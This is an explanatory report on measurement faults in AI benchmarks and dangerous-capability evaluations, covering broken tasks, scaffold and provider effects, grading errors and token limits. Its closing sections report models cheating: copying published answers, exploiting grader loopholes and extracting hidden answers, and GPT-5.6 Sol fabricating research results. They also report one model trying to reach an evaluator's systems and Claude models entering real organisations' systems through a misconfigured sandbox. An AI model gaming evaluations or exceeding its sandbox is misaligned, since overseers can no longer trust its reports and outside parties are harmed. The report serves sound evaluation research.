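A task can also be broken on the day of its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

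OpenAI sorted the faults into four main groups: tests that require details the instructions never mention, instructions that omit requirements, tests that accept incomplete solutions, and instructions that mislead the model. None of these faults is drift, because they would exist even if every package had stayed at its original version.

The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the total leaves out faults that the filter missed, and some of their judgments about what a model could reasonably infer are debatable. Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best models have reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

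Rerunning the reference solution can help distinguish environment drift from faults in the original task. If the solution passes in the original image and repeatedly fails in a new build, the environment has probably drifted. If it passes in both but the tests reject other correct solutions, the task was probably faulty from the start. In the Terminal-Bench task polyglot-c-py, for example, the test required a folder to contain only one file, so it rejected agents that had compiled their program there, even though the instructions allowed this. After the task was repaired, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

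On Terminal-Bench 2.0, original faults like this distorted scores far more than drift did. Five tasks whose verifiers had rejected valid solutions account for about 63% of all the change in pass rates on the 28 repaired tasks. Freezing the environment would have preserved those faults. But correcting them changes the test, so old and new scores are no longer comparable. Terminal-Bench now raises the first number of its version when a release changes the tasks or the agent's environment, and evaluators then have to run their agents again.

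## Audits of public leaderboards and conflicting published scores

Version numbers help only if readers compare scores from the same version. Two sources often publish different scores for one model on one benchmark. Both scores can be accurate, for example if the testers ran different subsets of the tasks or accessed the model through different companies. In other cases, part of the testing system failed and nobody noticed.

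### Different tasks and a three-part upgrade

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need network access or because the project's code is incompatible with the listed package versions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Anthropic later repaired the tasks it had left out and used all 500.

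Leaving out tasks changes a score only if the model does better or worse on them than on the rest:

rise in score = (m/500) · (s − e)

Here m is the number of tasks left out, s is the share of attempted tasks that the model solves, and e is the share of the omitted tasks that it would have solved. The score rises most if the model solves every task it attempts and would have failed all the others. That maximum rise is 3.2 points for Epoch AI's subset, 4.6 for OpenAI's and 2.2 for Anthropic's.

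The real effect is probably much smaller. At least one run on the SWE-bench developers' machines solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. Without the 16 tasks, GPT-5 mini's score on those machines would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Leaving out a broken task is also fairer than counting it as a failure, which would penalise the model for a fault in the tester's machines.

An upgrade to Epoch AI's own test had a larger effect. Version 2.0.0, released on 12 February 2026, changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together. Epoch AI then retested the most important models and found their scores had improved significantly. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the rise came from each change. Testing every combination of old and new settings would take eight sets of runs per model, and even changing one setting at a time would take several.

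Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out results from before version 2.0.0. This is sensible, because mixing older and newer results would make part of the upgrade's effect on scores look like progress in the models. A reader can still make that mistake by comparing a score copied from the site in January 2026 with a newer model's score.

### The company that serves the model

Anyone can download an open model, so many companies run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies, averaging four runs and changing nothing else. Scores differed between companies for every model, though by varying amounts. Besides the empty and truncated replies mentioned earlier, Epoch AI found several causes:

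- Some companies rejected requests because of limits on how many they would accept.
- Some enforced a lower maximum length than they advertised. The model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test, and some companies allow fewer.
- A few replies took longer than the 10-minute limit.
- Occasionally a model repeated the same text until it reached the maximum length.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for reasoning effort when requests came through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

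Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so the differences in this experiment reflect the reliability of the companies' services as well as the quality of the models' answers. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI normally makes sure no such failures remain. Companies also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is awkward for evaluators who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

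A company can also change the model it serves without changing the model's name. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version on the day the update came out and kept the same address for requests. Two evaluators who used that address a day apart, one before the switch and one after, would have tested different models. By default, OpenRouter could send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy.

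The interface used to call a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions, the message format that most providers support. This is larger than the 11- and 15-point scaffold gaps Epoch AI reports on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax's result is probably an extreme case, since OpenAI reports a gain of at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer interface.

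### A 36-point disagreement about gpt-oss

OpenAI published a SWE-bench Verified score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 26%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) looks for the cause in the leaderboard's logs and reports that the model tried 860 times to use apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the scaffold did not provide. The model had learned to use this tool in training and kept trying to call it, which can look like hallucination.

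OpenAI had not published its scaffold, so Mavrin reconstructed the tools using a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. He gave it prompts without any tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to use. The model described more than 170 tools when asked about them, but it called only a few in practice. Mavrin then built a scaffold that provided those few tools and used the message format from the model's training instead of converting messages to and from Chat Completions. These are the SWE-bench Verified results for gpt-oss-20b:

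| Reasoning effort | OpenAI's score (%) | Mavrin's score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| Medium | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |

This is good evidence that OpenAI's scores for the smaller model are genuine, though Mavrin made the high-effort score somewhat easier to reach by restarting attempts that ran out of space for text. He changed the tools and the message format together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. He also didn't rerun gpt-oss-120b. A mismatch between model and scaffold probably explains its 36-point gap, but the evidence for this comes from the smaller model and the 860 failed calls.

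### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make scores comparable. They wanted to run the same models with the same scaffolds on many benchmarks, report what each run cost, and publish the logs. Before HAL, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, only two of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks had been used to test four or more of the chosen models with a single scaffold.

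The team made 21,730 attempts with nine models for about $40,000. Running hundreds of virtual machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The team also wrote a general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, to compare with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, the specialised SWE-Agent usually did much better than the Generalist. The table shows some of the results:

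| Model | SWE-Agent (%) | Generalist (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| o3 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 12 | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Most of these scores are uncertain because they come from a single run, as repeating every run would have cost too much. The leaderboard's page for this benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists a later second run of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent that scored 68%, 14 points more than the first. The 12-point gap between the model's scores with different scaffolds is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the scaffolds.

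The gaps for OpenAI's models are far too large to be due to chance. A model that solves none of 50 tasks probably has a true success rate below 6%, yet o3 solved 23 of the same tasks with SWE-Agent. The run that solved none didn't just crash at the start, because it used hundreds of dollars' worth of model calls. The Generalist may have suited o3 as badly as the public leaderboard's scaffold suited gpt-oss, or a fault may have lost o3's finished patches. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

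### Four CORE-Bench scores for one model

HAL's maintainers saw the effect of scaffolds again in late 2025, when they tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold for the benchmark, and 33% with the Generalist (*Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, leaderboard page). Days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did much better with Claude Code. They checked his result and reported it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). The model scored 78% with Claude Code, which rose to 95% after they corrected the grading.

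Claude Code did not help every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 | −9 |

The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's 9-point loss amounts to four tasks. Its score with CORE-Agent also fell from 51% to 42% when it used high reasoning effort, so the loss may be due to chance. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks and is almost certainly real. The maintainers don't know the cause. They suggest Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models but hinder strong ones.

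#### The grading errors

The numerical results in CORE-Bench's papers can vary slightly between runs. To decide how much variation to allow, the designers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. The standard formula for three runs is:

mean ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives 0.8471, 0.8475 and 0.8479, then s is 0.0004 and the verifier accepts answers within about 0.002 of the mean. But if the code gives 0.8471 every time, s and the interval's width are both zero, so an agent that reports 0.84710001 because of a rounding difference fails.

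Other questions were ambiguous, and the verifier rejected answers based on reasonable interpretations. These two kinds of fault affected eight tasks, and the maintainers accepted Opus 4.5's answers on all eight after checking them by hand. They also removed a ninth task because the dataset it needed was no longer online, which is the only one of these faults that counts as dependency drift.

The maintainers corrected the grading by hand only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists both the automatic and corrected scores for that run, but only automatic scores for the others. The fair comparison is therefore between Sonnet 4.5's 62% and Opus 4.5's automatic score of 78%, not its corrected score of 95%. Correcting the other runs might raise their scores less, since the maintainers found that many of the grading faults appear only when an agent is good enough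 to reach a correct answer by an unexpected route. The best agents solved about 20% of the benchmark when the maintainers designed it.

### An agent that the grader often skipped

HAL tested three scaffolds on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In December 2025 it withdrew the Few-Shot scaffold because the examples in its prompt included tasks from the test, according to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*. The remaining two were the Generalist and Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark.

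*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined these results using HAL's published logs, without running any agents. (Liu also co-wrote, with Han, the comparison of coding scaffolds described earlier.) The audit covers nine models that used both scaffolds, and the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the airline's database. On these tasks, the models scored 13 points lower with the Generalist scaffold than with Tool-Calling, which suggests that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces performance.

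The gap arose because τ-bench's grader scores an attempt only after the conversation has formally ended. This happens when the agent calls certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. If a customer asks to change a flight, for example, the Generalist makes the change, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with a stop signal, so the conversation never formally ends and the grader never checks the database. HAL recorded these attempts as failures.

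The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the same version of the environment and applied τ-bench's own grading rule. The Generalist's average rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the gap between them disappeared. These are the results for each model, with Tool-Calling's scores also regraded:

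| Model | Tool-Calling (%) | Generalist, as published (%) | Generalist, all graded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |

The Generalist's score rose for all nine models. The order of the two scaffolds changed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the remaining differences for individual models are too small to interpret because each score comes from one or two runs.

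Equal scores don't necessarily mean the scaffolds are equally good. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that require looking something up but not changing anything. τ-bench passes such a task if the database is unchanged at the end, so even an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that do require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu confirmed that the agent had made the required change in all 23 attempts behind that smaller gain. Regrading corrected the unequal treatment of the two scaffolds but didn't fix the weakness in τ-bench's rule for lookup tasks.

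Liu tested the replay method on attempts that the original grader had scored. It reproduced 97% of the verdicts for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist. In nearly all the Generalist's mismatches, the replay failed an attempt that the original grader had passed. If the replay made similar mistakes on the ungraded attempts, the Generalist's true score is higher than 43%.

### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

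HAL also reported some costs at twice their true value. Its logging software creates an outer record when the scaffold's library makes a model call, and sometimes a second record when the provider's library passes the call on. The leaderboard's code added both. Liu compared the totals for 134 runs with the outer records alone and found that 70 showed exactly double the correct usage, while 46 were correct. For example, Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort was listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99.

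The code doubled some costs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the provider, so the error could change the order of agents by cost. For example, a $10 run reported as $20 looks more expensive than a correctly reported $15 run. This matters for HAL in particular because it was meant to show which agents give the best accuracy for their cost.

A third fault added the grader's actions to the records of what agents did. To find the correct final state of the database, τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

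Someone who trains a model on these records, or uses them to study agents' behaviour, would mistake the grader's work for the agent's. Deleting the actions at the end of each record doesn't fully solve the problem, because the grader's actions are sometimes in the middle. In the first analysis, Liu assumed that they always came last and so missed 73 of the Generalist's attempts, an error Liu later corrected.

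### Regrading that changed or destroyed scores

Liu also examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that includes a command for regrading saved attempts, so that old results remain comparable when the grading code changes. Liu regraded saved files with several versions of τ²-bench and found three kinds of effect.

The developers had fixed errors in the grader for the banking tasks and warned users that scores would change. Regrading reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 leaderboard entries. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

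A new version changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The developers listed the changes but did not warn that new scores were no longer comparable with old ones. Regrading 800 old attempts under the new criteria changed 77 verdicts, with some passes becoming failures and some failures becoming passes. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

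The telecom tasks had the most serious fault. τ²-bench has a solo mode, in which the agent uses the customer's tools itself instead of talking to a simulated customer. The regrading command detects this mode by checking for one agent's name. Four saved files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command set up the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but still reported a final score.

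The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with the largest drop from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent that the command does recognise kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drops. Liu's audit contains no evidence that these four wrong scores reached the public leaderboard, but researchers who regrade old files and look only at the final number could be misled.

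### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. The maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three. By then they had added notes to the leaderboard, in which they describe the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, say that costs are too high by different amounts in different rows, and tell users to remove the reference actions from the records. The original scores, costs and records are still in place. As of 3 November, the τ²-bench developers had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was waiting for approval.

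Liu proposes a check for each fault:

| Fault | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded attempts count as failures | Publish the share of attempts that the grader scored |
| Costs count some calls twice | Add up only the outermost record of each call, and publish the ratio of the two totals |
| Records mix agent and grader actions | Label each action with whoever took it |
| Regrading changes scores | Name the version of the grader and tasks, list every changed verdict, and stop if too many replayed actions fail |
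| Corrections don't reach people who have downloaded the data | Store a machine-readable list of errors with the data |

These checks need only information that the testing system already has. The first would have exposed the airline problem immediately, because a score of 30% with only 51% of attempts graded is incomplete. It would not have found the CORE-Bench errors, because the grader ran on every answer but applied a faulty rule. Carlini identified those errors, and the maintainers then checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand.

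Liu expects similar faults on other leaderboards, since many of them combine scaffolds, logging software and graders written by different people. The argument is plausible, but an audit of two leaderboards can't show how common such faults are.

### Consequences for studies that reuse the data

The ungraded attempts also affect research based on HAL's data, including Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates. The archive stores these attempts as zeros, so a statistical model treats them as real failures.

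The fault lowered GPT-4.1's score by 7 points and o4-mini's by 20. In a statistical model, such unequal losses appear as a model–scaffold interaction, which makes rankings of models look less reliable. An equal loss for every model would not have affected the estimates for ranking models.

Liu's figures give a rough idea of the size of this error. Across the nine models, the gap between the scaffolds has a standard deviation of about 11 points in the published scores and 7 points after regrading, so regrading cuts the variance by more than half. With so few runs, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the corrected scores provide little evidence that these two scaffolds suit different models.

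Hardy and colleagues therefore probably underestimated the reliability of model rankings on τ-bench Airline, which they put at 0.572. In the worked example from the section on statistical theory, halving the interaction variance raises the reliability of a 100-task test from 0.65 to 0.77. The correction for τ-bench could be larger or smaller, because Hardy and colleagues used log-odds and a wider set of models and tasks. They list three scaffolds for this benchmark, which suggests that their data include the withdrawn Few-Shot runs.

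This fault depends on how τ-bench ends conversations, so it gives no reason to doubt the separate estimates for the other eight benchmarks. It could slightly affect the joint analysis of all nine. An analyst can correct the airline data by regrading the missing attempts with Liu's published code. Deleting the Generalist's results instead would leave Tool-Calling as the only valid scaffold, and one scaffold is too few to estimate an interaction.

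Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use other HAL results to argue that scaffolds often affect scores on long tasks more than the choice among leading models does. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, they cite gaps between SWE-Agent and the Generalist of 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini, and call these much larger than the differences between models with either scaffold. This holds for these three models, which differ by 22 points with SWE-Agent and about 30 with the Generalist, but not for the whole leaderboard, where SWE-Agent's scores range from 0% to 72%.

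This disagreement is partly about which models to include. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, which makes the scaffold's share of the variation larger. Data quality also matters. Liu checked the costs on SWE-bench Verified Mini but did not regrade its results, so the large gaps could be real. But they involve the same Generalist scaffold, and o3's score of zero needs an explanation before anyone uses it to measure how much scaffolds matter.

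## What environment errors do to dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attack a company's network without human help or automate AI research. Evaluators usually compare the result with a threshold, above which the developer should add safeguards or hold the model back. A fault in the test environment that lowers scores can therefore lead a company to release a dangerous model, whereas on a public leaderboard it may lead some customers to choose the wrong product. Even a fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount, which wouldn't change a leaderboard's ranking, can put every model below the threshold.

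Some thresholds are average scores, but in other cases a single success is enough to cause concern, because an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once.

### A missing tool and a leaked answer

Suppose a safety team has 40 hacking tasks and treats a score of 50% as dangerous. The model can solve 60% of them, or 24 tasks, but the container image lacks a tool that 10 of the tasks require. If those 10 are of average difficulty, the model solves 60% of the other 30, which is 18 tasks. It scores 45%, so the team concludes that the model is below the threshold.

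In general, if a share b of the tasks is impossible and those tasks are of average difficulty for the model, then:

measured score = true score × (1 − b)

The loss can also be larger or smaller than this. The model's score falls to 35% if it would have solved all 10 of the broken tasks, and stays at 60% if it would have failed them all.

A leaked answer has the opposite effect. Suppose a weaker model can solve 40% of the tasks, but somebody left the answers to 10 of them in files it can read. The model copies those 10 answers and solves 12 of the other 30 tasks without copying, for a score of 55%.

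| Model and environment | Tasks solved | Score | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, sound environment | 24 | 60% | Above |
| Stronger model, missing tool | 18 | 45% | Below |
| Weaker model, sound environment | 16 | 40% | Below |
| Weaker model, leaked answers | 22 | 55% | Above |

If the developer believes the 45%, it may release the stronger model without the safeguards it needs. The developer can't undo that mistake if the model is open, because people can remove the safeguards and keep copies that the developer can't withdraw, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Believing the 55% is usually less harmful, but it can delay a useful model and take up safety staff's time.

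Failures are also harder to check than successes. An evaluator can confirm a success by reading the transcript and checking that the model solved the task without cheating. To interpret a failure, the evaluator has to know whether the task was solvable in that environment, with that scaffold and budget. AISI lists bugs that block tasks among the reasons a pass rate can understate what a model can do.

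### When one success is enough

The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's tests, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The two most reliable models completed the attack in six and seven of 10 attempts.

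A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts. If infrastructure errors ended three of those attempts, the chance would fall to 52%. With only five attempts, it would be 41%. In earlier tests on the same network, AISI gave three older models about 15 attempts each with a limit of 10 million tokens, but only five each with a limit of 100 million. No model has completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so only the five longer attempts per model could have produced a complete success.

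The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one in some ways, because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has initial access. The way the model was hosted also limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

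### Token limits

Evaluators try to get the best performance a model is capable of, because a determined attacker would do the same. This is called elicitation, and it includes choosing a suitable scaffold, supplying tools, and allowing enough tokens and attempts.

AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether the usual token limits were too low. They ran recent and older models on private hacking tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limits than older ones did. AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

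A token limit can be a realistic part of a test if attackers face a similar limit. But AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Few serious attackers would find that prohibitive, so a much lower limit is hard to justify as realistic.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of token limits as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a given chance of completing. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon at an 80% chance of success was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

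The token limit also affects forecasts. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% more steeply when measured at 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A developer who planned safeguards around the slower trend would have them ready too late.

#### Where more tokens help less

The effect of the limit depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task 10 times using the same scaffold, and in five of those attempts it received feedback on whether an answer was correct.

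| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Coding | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
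| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already high. HealthBench's usual budget is low, yet multiplying it by 625 made almost no difference. But HealthBench measures clinical reasoning, so this result is only weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's data on 71 hacking tasks. All 10 models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores probably understate what the models can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly found no plateau in the performance of seven models on two simulated networks.

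#### Too much help

Generous elicitation can also inflate a result. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not.

Such feedback is more realistic for some risks than for others. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so it is reasonable to tell the model this in a hacking test. Someone following a model's advice on an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may have no such signal. Giving the model feedback in both tests could therefore produce a fair estimate of the hacking risk but exaggerate the laboratory risk.

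#### Comparisons that survived a change of budget

AISI's study of open models shows that a comparison between models can be sound even if their absolute scores are not. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. So a higher limit can greatly lengthen the time horizon without changing the estimated lag between open and closed models.

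AISI did not tailor its setup to the open models and says this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. Such an error is dangerous because it would lead defenders to overestimate how long they have before open models catch up.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, measures their time horizons on software, machine-learning and security tasks. It normally reports the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in the main set. The runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious successes.

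#### Two evaluation harnesses

In 2026, METR moved from its own evaluation harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. To find out whether the move affected its results, it compared five models on the same tasks with both. These are the 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
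| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's prompts and other parts of its scaffold suited those two models better. The other three models showed no significant difference. On a newer set of tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons with both harnesses. Changing harnesses therefore had a real but small effect, well within the uncertainty of each estimate.

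#### Developers' own scaffolds

METR has also tested the objection that its simple scaffolds hold models back. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5. To measure the uncertainty, it recalculated the models' horizons many times with randomly redrawn tasks and attempts. Claude Code beat the default scaffold in 50.7% of these recalculations and Codex did in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon.

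While looking for technical reasons why the companies' scaffolds had failed some tasks, METR found that its grading code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It regraded those attempts. Without the regrading, the results would have wrongly favoured the default scaffolds.

An earlier comparison showed a clearer difference between scaffolds. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The task sets differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a safety team that used only Codex because it assumed the developer's scaffold was best could have underestimated the model's time horizon by more than half.

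### Leaked answers and loopholes in grading

CAISI searched its own evaluation logs for successes that did not reflect the intended skill. A language model flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed each case. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online in three cases and o3 had in one. Agents had also found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

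If a model attempts each of 40 tasks once, three copied answers could raise its score by as much as 7.5 points, enough to move it across a nearby threshold. The same three answers would raise the score less if the model made several attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five successes by o4-mini that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. These added only 1 point to the score because there were 498 tasks.

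Another benchmark, CVE-Bench, tests whether agents can exploit a particular known weakness in a server. The grader checked only whether the attack had the right effect on the server, and five models found other ways to produce that effect. Such a success may still show some ability to cause harm, which copying a published answer does not, but in both cases the score no longer measures the skill in the task description.

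CAISI concludes that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though its search could have missed cases. It also cites a larger effect reported by Scale AI, where models' performance fell by about 15% after the company blocked a website that hosted answers to many benchmarks.

#### A measurement that METR could not use

Loopholes had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the tasks' rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

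| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Exclude | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | – |

When a model takes a shortcut, counting the run as a failure can be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why its interval is so wide.

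METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Research & Development World reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the safety document it published with the model.

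In AISI's hacking tests, the rate of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of these attempts may not have affected any score. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results and that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them.

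### Tests that differed from their description

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible. An ordinary score would have recorded only a failure, as in the example of the missing tool. But the model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information.

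Several tests of Anthropic's models had more serious consequences. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environments connected to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. The same outside company had built all the tests.

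The fault was hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

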